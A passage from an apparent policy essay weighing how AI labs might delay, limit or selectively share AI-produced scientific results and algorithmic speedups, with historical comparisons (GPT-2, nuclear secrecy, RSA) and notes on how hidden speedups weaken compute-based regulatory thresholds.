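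Finally, good scientific practice can reveal a lab's methods. AGMAI asks labs to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time and cost of each result, and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. Scientists need this information to judge the work, but competitors can also use it to learn which approaches succeed and how much computing they take. A competitor could train its own models on complete records of the reasoning. The published proofs may help with training too, especially those in Lean, which a computer can check. However, a few hundred proofs are a small amount of training data, and OpenAI released only ten summaries of reasoning.

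### Delay

A lab that doesn't want to publish everything at once has several options, which differ in how much they hinder science and how long they are likely to keep a speedup from followers.

| Option | Cost to science | Likely lifetime of the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Everyone waits, and some repeat the work | The length of the delay, or less if others find it |
| Results without methods | Small for a molecule or material, large for a theorem | Months, or longer if the find depends on one firm's systems |
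| Papers or proofs without code | Universities and small companies must rebuild it | Days to months |
| Sharing with selected researchers | Most scientists can't check or extend the work | Until the first leak |
| Legal control | Officials may restrict harmless research | Possibly years at home, but no protection from rediscovery abroad |

A delay is worth less when more labs are looking for the same result. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each follower has a 5% chance per month of making the same find. With a six-month delay, the leader stays ahead of any particular follower for 5.3 months on average. With five followers, the average time until one of them makes the find or the delay ends is only about 3.5 months. If that follower then publishes, all the others have it too.

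A leader that delays publishing a discovery can lose the credit for it. If Anthropic had waited one more day to publish its proof of VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI would have published first. In medicine, a six-month delay would make patients wait that much longer for a better treatment. These are good reasons to delay only the speedups, since scientists lose very little if Google uses a scheduling rule for a year before publishing it.

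### Results without methods

This option makes little sense for a theorem, because mathematicians need the proof to know that the theorem is true and to learn from it. OpenAI tried something close to this option in 2026, when it said it had many results but gave no details. AGMAI's survey was about how to handle that situation.

Selective publication suits molecules, materials and geometric arrangements, which others can test directly. It can also protect speedups. For example, Google could say that AlphaEvolve had improved a TPU circuit without helping anyone copy the improvement. A speedup is likely to stay secret longest when it depends on chips or software that only one company has. For a widely useful training method, Cottier's estimate of about six months for GPT-3 is a rough comparison.

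### Papers and proofs without code

Strong teams can often write the missing code quickly. OpenAI's October proof did not construct a matrix multiplication algorithm, and Shpilka supplied one three weeks later. OpenEvolve took six days, though it started from a detailed description.

In an older case, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but initially withheld the parameters of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Later that year, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students wanted to show how easily a malicious person could do the same.

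Withholding code or parameters hurts scientists more than it hurts a well-funded follower, which can pay engineers to rebuild what is missing. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and by 2021 it featured in 65 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, or about 3% of the total. Few universities could have trained large models themselves. Besiroglu and colleagues count 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, only one of which came from academic institutions alone.

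### Sharing with selected researchers

A lab can give its methods to researchers it trusts and ask them not to share the methods further. A University of Washington team did this with the largest version of Grover, a model that writes fake news so that others can learn to detect it. The team sent it to researchers who asked by email, then released it to everyone several months later.

This lets some outsiders check the work, but it favours scientists whom the lab knows and likes. Secrets are also hard to keep in a large group. If 50 people receive a method and each has a 1% chance per month of leaking it, the chance of a leak within six months is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Tools are safer to share than methods, because scientists can run a program on the lab's computers without receiving the code. Google similarly sells access to AlphaEvolve through its cloud service.

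### Legal control of ideas

Governments could forbid labs to publish or export certain algorithms, but so far they have mostly controlled chips and models. In early 2025, the Biden administration limited sales of advanced chips to most countries and banned exports of closed models' parameters to US adversaries, as Caputo (2025) describes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The Trump administration withdrew those rules that May. US export law generally exempts information that is already public, so a government would have to restrict an algorithm before it was published.

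The history of nuclear weapons shows how difficult it can be to publish some research and keep the rest secret. US law treats information about the weapons' design as secret from the moment someone produces it. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information.

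A state can keep a discovery secret for longer when few people work on the problem. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, discovered the method now known as RSA encryption, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers in the United States discovered it independently in 1977. AI labs use similar tools to search for speedups in the same few operations, so they may repeat each other's discoveries in much less than four years.

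A patent is a milder form of legal control. The inventor publishes the idea but can forbid others to use it for up to 20 years. However, US courts do not allow patents on mathematical formulas as such, and a lab would struggle to prove that a competitor was using its training method inside a private data centre.

Secret speedups also make legal compute thresholds less reliable. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If a lab halves the compute needed for training, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations takes 0.8 × 10²⁵ and falls below the threshold, although it is just as capable. Caputo proposes that regulators monitor algorithmic innovation as well as compute. A lab could report its speedups to regulators in confidence, so that they could adjust the threshold without revealing the method to followers.
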